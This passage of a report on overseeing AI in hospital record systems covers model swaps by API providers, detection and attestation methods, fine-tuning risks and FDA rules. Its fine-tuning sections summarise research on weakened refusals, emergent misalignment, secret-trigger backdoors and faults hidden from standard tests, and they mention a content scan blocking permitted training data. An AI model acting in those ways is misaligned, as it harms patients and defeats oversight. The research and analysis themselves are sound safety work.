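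Partial swaps are harder to detect because most answers still come from the right model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) test for swaps by requesting random numbers, which each model generates with its own biases. In one analysis, they typically needed about 8 requests to detect a service that sent 40% of requests to another model, and 64 if it sent 5%. Closely related models were much harder to tell apart. When they compared companies offering the same open-weight model, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in quantisation and software. A test sensitive enough to catch every swap would therefore wrongly flag many honest companies.

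*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these honest differences. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it. A change of settings tends to shift how surprising all the answers are, while a substitute model produces a few that stand out. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. The two-sample test, adjusted to tolerate the same differences, never detected it in the experiments that included that test.

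In one experiment, though, *API-TAIL* also detected none of the substitutions. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, run by its developer, which is the kind of swap a record vendor should expect. The method also requires a copy of the named model, so a hospital could not use it to check Claude or GPT-6.

### Resellers that serve another model

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access, often at a discount, to well-known models in countries where the developers do not offer it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three in detail. A fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, did not find the advertised model at 11 of 24 endpoints. Two of the services sold access to a model labeled GPT-5,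 but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

The researchers also gave the services questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprinting tool identified all three resellers' models as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers could not determine the cause. The tool may have been wrong, since it accepted 5% of substitutes in a controlled test, or the resellers may have changed something other than the model. Either way, a certifier who checked only the model's identity with this tool would have approved services that got most of the medical questions wrong.

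These results do not represent the ordinary market, because unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services. A large record vendor is unlikely to buy from them, but a small app developer looking for a cheap API might.

### What a small change does to 10,000 patients

Even an honest, minor model swap can affect patients. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* used GPT-4 to identify medical outcomes in follow-up interviews from a clinical trial. With the best prompt, GPT-4 found 95.7% of the true cases and correctly ruled out 95.2% of the others. When the researchers tested it on three dates between September 2023 and April 2025, both rates differed by more than chance would explain.

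Suppose a regulator approves a sepsis alert that catches 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis. The model's supplier then replaces it with one that catches 76% and raises false alarms for 12%. Of 10,000 patients, 500 develop sepsis.

| Per 10,000 patients | Approved model | Replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 400 | 380 | −20 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 100 | 120 | +20 |
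| False alarms | 950 | 1,140 | +190 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 25% | −5 points |

Overall accuracy falls only from 89.5% to 87.4%, but the hospital misses a fifth more cases and its nurses answer 190 more false alarms. If the supplier sent only a tenth of requests to the replacement, the hospital would miss about two more cases and have 19 more false alarms.

The hospital would struggle to notice this from its own results. It would need about 1,700 sepsis cases before the swap and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 76%, by the usual statistical standard. At this rate of sepsis, it would need about 34,000 patients in each period. A large hospital group could see that many within months, but a small rural hospital might need years, by which time the supplier would probably have changed the model again.

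### Pinned versions and change notices

The simplest precaution is to pin the version by requesting a dated release instead of an alias, which most providers allow. Pinning prevents planned upgrades from reaching patients without the host developer's agreement and gives the developer time to test a new version before switching. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends freezing versions, having found that newer models scored higher on average but were not reliably better.

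A host that pins a model version still relies on the provider to serve that version. Together redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 even though its name included a version number. In 2025 monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found no suspected changes at the 19 endpoints OpenAI ran itself, but they found one in GPT-4o when Azure served it. Pinning also doesn't prevent faults like Anthropic's, and it lasts only until the provider retires the version. A host can get firmer control by running an open-weight model itself, which *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests as a way to reduce the risk, but it would then have to do without the best closed models.

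A contract can also require the provider to announce changes in advance, which would have helped vendors keep their model cards current under ONC's 2024 rule. A notice shows that the provider has decided to make a change, and perhaps why. The absence of a notice proves much less, because the provider may not know about a fault, may consider a change too small to mention, or may, like a gateway, rely on another company that gave it no notice.

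A host also needs enough notice to act on a model change. Tursio, a software company, took a couple of months to move its product to a new model version for the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a standard procedure, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). A hospital product that needs clinical review would probably take longer, so two weeks' notice of a model's retirement could force the vendor to choose between using an untested model and taking the product offline.

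### Tests run by the host

A host can check the model's work directly with a regression test, a fixed set of cases that it runs before and after every change. Tursio's engineers first run the test set on the new version, then rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail and repeat the tests until all pass. They then run the product's existing workload to check that nothing else has broken.

Silent version changes are another reason to test, besides planned upgrades. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* notes that clinical teams cannot reliably detect them, and proposes a fixed panel of questions to show whether a model's behaviour has shifted. The idea comes from medical laboratories, which regularly run samples with known results through their machines.

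For the sepsis alert, a vendor could keep several thousand past patients' records, with names removed, and send them through the API every week. Comparing new and old answers for the same patients would generally require fewer cases than a hospital would need to compare this year's patients with last year's. The vendor also wouldn't have to wait for new patients to fall ill. Of all the precautions, this one comes closest to what a hospital wants to know, because it measures the alert's performance regardless of which model the alert uses.

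The result is valid only for the cases tested and the day of the test. Sepsis may look different in patients whom the stored records represent poorly, such as young children, and a model could get worse for them without affecting the score. A supplier could also learn to recognise the records if the vendor sent the same ones every week, so the vendor should replace some and mix them with ordinary requests. It must first measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Otherwise it will either ignore real changes or suspend a working alert.

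### Hardware attestation

Of these precautions, only hardware attestation can identify the model without relying on the supplier's word. In hardware attestation, a chip produces a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. US health IT rules use "attestation" differently, to mean a self-declaration. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how hardware attestation could work for a model whose developer wants to keep it secret.

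The supplier runs the model in a sealed part of the computer that its staff cannot alter unnoticed. The chip records which server program starts there. That program is open source, so anyone can check what it does. It calculates a digest of the model file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single parameter, and the digest becomes part of a signed proof. The host checks the signature and compares the digest with the approved one. An independent auditor can test the same file beforehand and publish the results with the file's digest. The host can then connect those results to the model that is answering without seeing the file.

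Attestation appears to add modest computing overhead. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with 64 simultaneous requests, attestation reduced the model's output by less than 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first token. They did not measure these effects for the much larger models that companies spread across many chips.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that attestation transfers trust to the chip's manufacturer, whose secret keys and built-in software must be secure. The chip must also resist attacks that extract secrets from physical traces such as its power use. The approach the paper describes works only on certain graphics chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A mathematical proof would avoid trusting the manufacturer, but the most efficient system the paper cites takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as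 the model takes to read the prompt. A signed receipt from the supplier takes far less computation, but the host must then take the word of the company it wants to check.

Attestation proves that a particular file is running, but not that it detects sepsis well in a particular hospital. It also covers only what the sealed system records, so the digest will still match if a gateway shortens the prompt or adds its own instructions before the request arrives.

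A certifier could use proof of the model's identity to prevent a supplier from swapping the model unnoticed after the host is certified. The certificate would list the approved model's digest, and the record system would refuse to display a score from any other model. But an urgent correction to the model would also switch off the warning until someone approved the new digest. Such a rule would need a legal procedure for approving changes quickly, and suppliers willing to offer the proof.

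## What fine-tuning does to an approved model

Listing a model's digest on its certificate would make most fine-tuning detectable, because even a short training run changes the parameters and therefore the digest. But the new digest would not show how the model's behaviour had changed. Researchers have measured such changes since 2023, mostly in language models, and have found that training on one task can alter how a model handles unrelated ones.

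### Adapters

To fine-tune a language model, a developer collects prompts and the answers the model should give. The training software calculates how likely the model is to produce each answer, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make those answers more likely. OpenAI's commercial service will start a fine-tuning job with ten examples, though OpenAI recommends 50, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*.

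Developers often leave the original parameters alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software combines with them. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the change to each table is the product of two much narrower tables:

adapted table = original table + scale × (narrow table A × narrow table B)

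A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32 needs two tables, one of 4,096 by 32 and one of 32 by 4,096, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Even rank 32 can be more than necessary. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, changed the behaviour of a model with 14 billion parameters using a single adapter of rank 1, whose two tables are one column and one row.

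Because an adapter can be a separate file, a record system could load the approved model, with its digest unchanged, and then add an adapter that nobody has approved. A certificate would have to list the digests of both files. A vendor could also run one base model with a different adapter for each hospital, so the same product would behave differently at each site.

None of this requires changing the host, which keeps its name, interface and certificate. *Fine-Tuning Together* (malenaLS, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Oracle Health, a health-record vendor, used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini in a clinical assistant. A doctor using such an assistant could not tell from the screen when the vendor had retrained it.

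The risks of fine-tuning depend on the type of model. Epic's sepsis model returns only a score, so the danger is that local training makes the score less accurate. With a language model that summarises records and answers questions, local training can also lead it to give dangerous advice or comply with requests it used to refuse.

### Who can fine-tune, and who would know

| Who fine-tunes | How | Who would know |
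|---|---|---|
| The model's maker | Trains the model further and keeps the old alias | The maker |
| The record vendor | Uploads examples to a cloud service | The vendor and the cloud company |
| The hospital | Uses training tools from the vendor | The hospital, and the vendor if its staff help |
| The vendor or the hospital | Trains an open-weight model on its own server | Only the organisation that did the training |

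None of these routes automatically informs a certifier. Nurses might notice strange answers, but they could not tell the effects of fine-tuning from the model's ordinary mistakes. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues argue in *SafeTune* (2026) that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage, but that is true only if they look for it. A hospital team that retrained a model to write better discharge summaries would test the summaries, but might never check whether the model still refused to help someone plan an overdose.

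### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Language model developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this training survives fine-tuning by customers. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, such as fraud and malware. GPT-4 rated how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share with the worst rating.

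They then fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful purpose.

| Model and training data | Worst-rated answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or examples in which the assistant always complies with the user may teach it to comply more generally. The damage varied by subject, and refusals of malware and fraud requests weakened more than most. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, the share of responses given the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

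These models are now old, but Seth and colleagues report that other researchers have reproduced the effect in several families of open-weight models, including with LoRA adapters.

Adding 500 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Doubling the number to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

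In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The team expected the model to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

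*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers generated 6,000 questions for each field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it misbehave on unrelated questions, while training on correct answers did not. The subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than the obvious ones. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

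Other teams have found emergent misalignment in open-weight models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0% to 40.7% in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice.

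Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to "personas". They compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. Training on bad advice may therefore push a model towards a type of character it learned in its original training.

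This explanation is not settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some accounts emphasise the intent implied by the data and others the training process itself, and that differences between experiments have made it hard to test these accounts against each other. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. In their first experiment, 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct a misaligned model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

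Hospitals rarely train models on deliberately bad advice, so rates like these probably overstate their risk. Wang and colleagues also trained models on human-written data, and saw broad misbehaviour only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. But medical records do contain errors, and subtle ones are hard to remove from a large training set.

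### What medical training did to safety

Several 2026 studies tested medical models that developers had already released. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 risky medical queries about subjects such as drug interactions, overdoses and covert poisoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical version of it, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and most of those contained details that someone could act on. A different medical version of the same model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%. A certifier who knew only that the developer had trained the model on medical data could not have predicted either figure.

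*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test that uses multi-turn conversations, compared two sizes of a general model with their medical versions. Medical training lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one, so the larger size did not prevent the drop.

The results are less discouraging in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which tested models on 270 harmful commands for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an alarm. Across 14 medical models and their general counterparts, medical training made no significant difference overall. Refusing to describe a poison may be a different skill from refusing to disconnect a device, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other.

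Fine-tuning can make a model much more accurate on the task it targets. A Microsoft blog post describes a demonstration in which training on a larger model's answers raised a smaller model's accuracy from 35% to 90%. A vendor chose this example, but people do fine-tune models to improve their performance on the target task.

Fine-tuning can also repair a model. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples, after which it passed their tests. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) restored refusals without further training. They identified the pattern of activity that accompanies refusal in the original model and strengthened it in the medical version's parameters. In one experiment, this cut the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%.

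### Checks by commercial fine-tuning services

Cloud companies run their own checks on customers' fine-tuning. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, illicit acts and advice that violates its policies. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category caused the block. It also advises customers to run tests suited to their own use.

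Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks at two stages for several GPT-4 models on Azure. Before training, software scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks it if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft records only whether the model is deployable, so a certifier could not learn from Microsoft's log how narrowly a model had passed.

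Scanning the data cannot prevent the kind of damage that Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca, because the data contains nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can seriously weaken a model's safety. The scan can also block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Ayala (2025) complained that Azure had rejected violent examples her organisation needed to train a classifier, even though the organisation had permission to adjust Azure's content filters.

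Tests of the finished model are better evidence, but they have also had faults. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer wrote that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this from happening again. The checks can also be too lenient. Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train models on recipes that included poisonous ingredients, and could then query them. Unless the researchers had an exemption, those models passed whatever checks applied at the time.

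Neither company's categories include wrong diagnoses or missed illnesses. A fine-tuned model that missed half of all sepsis cases could pass every check, and it would also pass the content filters that cloud companies apply to its answers.

Fewer customers will have even these checks in future. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its retirement schedule. Microsoft kept GPT-4o fine-tuning open to existing customers after OpenAI stopped offering it, and reported that hundreds of them used the fine-tuned models. Customers who move to open-weight models on their own servers will have no outside check on their training unless a regulator or a contract requires one.

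### A new evaluation after every run

A certifier could respond by requiring a new evaluation each time someone fine-tunes the model behind a certified product. Part of this would be cheap. The test by Domingues and colleagues is one of the most thorough available. It has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, with up to ten answers per item, and two AI judges rate each answer, which makes at most about 32,000 answers and 64,000 ratings. If each answer and each rating cost a tenth of a cent, the test would cost less than $100.

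Checking clinical accuracy takes much more data. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of sepsis cases that its retrained alert catches. If the true figure is about 80%, the hospital needs roughly 250 sepsis cases that it did not use for training. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, it needs records from about 5,000 patients to find that many cases. A large hospital group could take them from last year's records, but a rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need five years of records, and its patients and treatments may have changed in that time.

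Fine-tuning would also increase the number of evaluations. If each of the 95 organisations that used the second version of Epic's sepsis model in 2025 retrained it once a year, a certifier that had dealt with one vendor would have 95 evaluations a year to do for a single feature.

The rule would need a clear trigger. Computing power, which the EU uses as a threshold for modified general-purpose models, would be a poor one, since Qi's ten-example training run cost less than $0.20. A new digest for the model or its adapter is a better trigger because it catches every run, but it doesn't distinguish a trivial correction from a complete retraining. It also misses changes to the standing instructions that a host sends with each prompt, which a vendor might rewrite instead to avoid an evaluation.

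Suppliers can force an evaluation at a bad time. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, three months after giving notice, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. A hospital product built on one of them would need a new model, perhaps new training, and a new evaluation within those three months.

### What a standard test would not show

Even a prompt and well-funded evaluation could miss serious faults, and the most worrying are those that appear only in certain circumstances. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers reworded a remark about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

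They found the same pattern with insecure code. A model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code behaved almost perfectly on the standard questions, but misbehaved in 22.3% of answers when it had to answer in a format that resembled code. Later training on 10,000 harmless examples did not fully remove the problem. Wang and colleagues' repair with 200 examples may therefore have hidden some of the misbehaviour from their test.

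For a hospital, the equivalent of the fishing trip could be one department's note template, if the training examples in that template were unusually poor. An evaluator could find this problem only with prompts that resemble the training data. The evaluator would have to see the data, which may consist of confidential patient records, or rely on the hospital to write the prompts.

Someone could also hide a fault on purpose. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2% of harmful requests, which was close to normal. When they added a secret phrase to the same requests, the figure rose to 63.3%.

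Test results also depend on the questions asked. Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Rao and colleagues saw little change on such a test, because their misaligned models gave harmful answers mainly to innocent questions. Before Chhabra and colleagues repaired their medical model, it already refused every plain harmful request. It failed only under attack, either from the automated method or when the researchers manipulated how it chose its words, which got past its refusals up to 18.4% of the time.

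A single overall score can hide differences in how fine-tuned models misbehave. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour differed widely in what they did wrong. A certificate should therefore report each type of failure separately and include tests for the product's actual use.

### The case for local training

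Requiring an evaluation after every fine-tuning run would discourage fine-tuning, which some hospitals have good reasons to do. Microsoft recommends it for languages, dialects and cultures that a general model represents poorly, and for teaching a model an organisation's policies. A hospital whose patients describe their symptoms in a regional dialect could be safer with a fine-tuned model than with the approved original.

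All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied retrained the second version of Epic's sepsis alert model before using it, although the study could not show how much this helped. Certifying the original model would not have established that it worked at those hospitals either. A costly approval process could also lead hospitals to keep an older and worse model, as many did with Epic's first version.

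A reasonable compromise would be to run the cheap automated tests after every change and require a clinical evaluation only when the model influences urgent or dangerous decisions. The hospital would test the original and retrained models on the same local patients, whose data wasn't used in training, and switch only if the retrained model did better. Small hospitals could pool their records to get enough cases, although the pooled result might hide poor performance at one of them.

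## Rules that follow changes to the AI: the FDA and the EU

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure much like this compromise. A manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance on how it will change an AI product and which tests each new version must pass. But the procedure covers only medical devices, and much of the decision support in hospital record systems does not count as a device. ONC pointed to the FDA when it repealed its model card requirement, so the boundary between devices and other software now matters more. The EU regulates more of this software and also places duties on the company that makes the underlying model.

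### When a sepsis alert is a medical device

Software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device under US law, even if it is one feature of a larger product. A record system can therefore contain a regulated sepsis alert and an unregulated appointment calendar. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from the definition, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

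1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

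A vendor judges for itself whether its software qualifies and does not need the FDA to confirm this. Software that relies only on discrete measurements generally qualifies under the first condition, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, so an alert that uses temperatures and laboratory results has a good case under that condition.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software failed the third condition if it supported time-critical decisions, as a sepsis alert does. The National Law Review reported that the FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and removed the reference to time-critical decisions from its account of the condition. The agency also said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", provided the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's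 *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate".

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions Congress never wrote and held back useful products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA had made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

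The fourth condition is probably now the main barrier for a sepsis alert. A vendor can list the measurements that contributed most to a score, but a nurse cannot retrace how a model combined a hundred of them, and has little time to try. If a vendor persuades the FDA that such a list is enough, it can sell the alert without federal review of its accuracy.

### What one company had to show

Bayesian Health took its sepsis alert through FDA review. The alert runs in the cloud, reads 115 items from a patient's record and displays "Sepsis Risk High" inside the hospital's record system, whichever vendor made that system. Under ONC's 2024 rule, nobody had to fill in a model card for an outside product like this. The FDA's requirements apply to the alert's manufacturer, regardless of who owns the host software.

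The FDA's clearance documents (2026) contain more evidence than a model card was required to include. Bayesian tested the sepsis alert on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. A program first picked out the visits that clearly did not involve sepsis, and physicians judged the rest.

| Result | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis that the alert flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 | 79.4% |
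| Visits without sepsis that it left unflagged | 6,715 of 7,499 | 89.5% |
| Individual flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 | 11.7% |

Before the study, the company set a target for the first two rates. The lower end of each rate's 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) had to exceed 80%. The alert missed this target for sepsis cases, where the lower end was 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the alert, based on all the results together.

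Under the law, the FDA had to decide whether the alert was "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market. It compared the alert with Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction for patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Bayesian's alert monitors every adult patient continuously, which is harder because only about 3% of the visits in its study involved sepsis. The FDA's decision is defensible for that reason, but a target is a weak guarantee if a product can miss it and still reach the market, though hospitals can at least read about the miss in a public document.

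The FDA took nearly 14 months to clear the alert, from receiving the application on March 6, 2025 to granting clearance on April 30, 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Bayesian may have spent some of that time answering the agency's questions. The FDA did not authorise a plan for future changes, so the company would need a new clearance before making any change that could significantly affect the alert's safety or effectiveness.

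### A change control plan for a sepsis alert

A manufacturer with an authorised predetermined change control plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. It accepted the first plans as early as 2020, and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

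A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to FDA guidance issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates.

The invented plan below is for the alert in the earlier example, which catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis.

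| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model once a year on newer records of adult patients, with the same measurements as inputs |
| Protocol: data | Test on 20,000 patients, 1,000 of them with sepsis, from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Protocol: retraining | Keep the same type of model and fix the alert threshold before the test |
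| Protocol: performance | Release the new version only if the 95% confidence intervals lie above 75% for sepsis cases caught and below 11% for false alarms |
| Protocol: updates | Send hospitals the test results, monitor the new version and restore the old one if it does worse |
| Impact assessment | Weigh better detection against the risk of missing more cases in some groups, and report results by age, sex and race |

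With 1,000 sepsis cases, the margin of error on a rate near 80% is about 2.5 percentage points. A retrained model that still caught 80% would pass, since the lower end of its interval would be about 77.5%. The replacement model in the earlier example caught only 76%, so its interval would start at about 73.4% and the manufacturer could not release it. Its 12% false alarm rate would also fail.

The fixed pass mark is important because small losses could add up over several years if the manufacturer only had to show that each version was nearly as good as the last. The 2022 law guards against a similar problem between products. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one must use the version the FDA cleared, not one the manufacturer later changed under its plan.

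The FDA accepts only specific changes that a manufacturer can test and that keep the device within its intended use. A typical example is retraining on new data from the same kind of patients. Extending the adult alert to children would normally need a new application, as would most changes to the plan.

A plan can also cover local fine-tuning. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a different version and how it will test each version. This suits large hospital groups better than small hospitals with few sepsis cases.

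For changes made under the plan, the manufacturer keeps the test results in its own files and the FDA does not plan to review them again. An authorised plan replaces repeated outside review with a test that the FDA has approved but the manufacturer runs. The manufacturer could still cheat, but only by breaking a specific written promise. Under ONC's rule, by contrast, a vendor could swap the model without testing it.

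### Devices built on another company's model

It is hard to plan changes to a model that someone else owns. The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI on August 18, 2026. On its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the FDA stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. The comment period closed on October 19.

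The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device, "not the foundation model standing alone", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A foundation model is a large general model that other companies build products on. Two sepsis products that call the same language model would need separate evaluations because each has its own prompts, filters and screens. This is sensible because a good general model can perform badly with poor instructions, but the device's manufacturer is responsible for a component it may be unable to inspect.

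The tests would resemble how doctors are assessed. The manufacturer would first test the device with standard questions on clinical knowledge, safety and consistency, then check it in more realistic conditions. In a "shadow deployment", for instance, the device would process real patients' data without showing its answers to their doctors. The FDA would ask for more evidence for devices that acted more independently or whose mistakes could do more harm.

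The FDA recognises that the maker of the foundation model may change it after these tests. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible responses, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Getting authorisation beforehand is difficult if the manufacturer learns of the change only afterwards. The FDA therefore asked how manufacturers could detect such changes, and suggested contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

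Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, had suggested in 2024 that manufacturers repeat a performance test every night. This is the regression test described earlier, run more often. The manufacturer would have to choose the alarm threshold carefully, because if an unchanged model had a 5% chance of failing on any night, the test would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

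A manufacturer can also limit what the language model decides. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that, in Innolitics' description, uses AI for the conversation and a fixed protocol underneath. With this design, a new language model may phrase a question badly or misunderstand an answer, but it cannot change the medical rules.

### A confidential file on the model

The FDA also proposed a voluntary "master file" for foundation models. The developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's training data and known failures in medical use, and would promise to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

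This could solve part of the problem that record vendors faced with ONC's cards, because an AI company may tell a regulator things it would not tell a customer. But hospitals would not see the file, and the device's manufacturer might not either. A developer with millions of other customers has little reason to take part, and the FDA acknowledged the "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks that developers could use such disclosures to attract medical customers. That seems plausible for a company that wants hospital business, but the models the FDA knows the least about would be the least likely to have a voluntary file.

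### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA's most contentious question in the discussion paper is whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this idea. It argues that a study before launch examines one version of a model at one time and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted.

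The argument is strong for models that change often, but patients are at risk until monitoring detects a fault. A small hospital could take years to notice a modest fall in accuracy, so manufacturers would need to combine results from many hospitals.

The American Hospital Association has warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. If the FDA accepts the trade, it would therefore make sense for manufacturers to do most of the monitoring.

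Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance years after that.

### The EU's separate duties for systems and models

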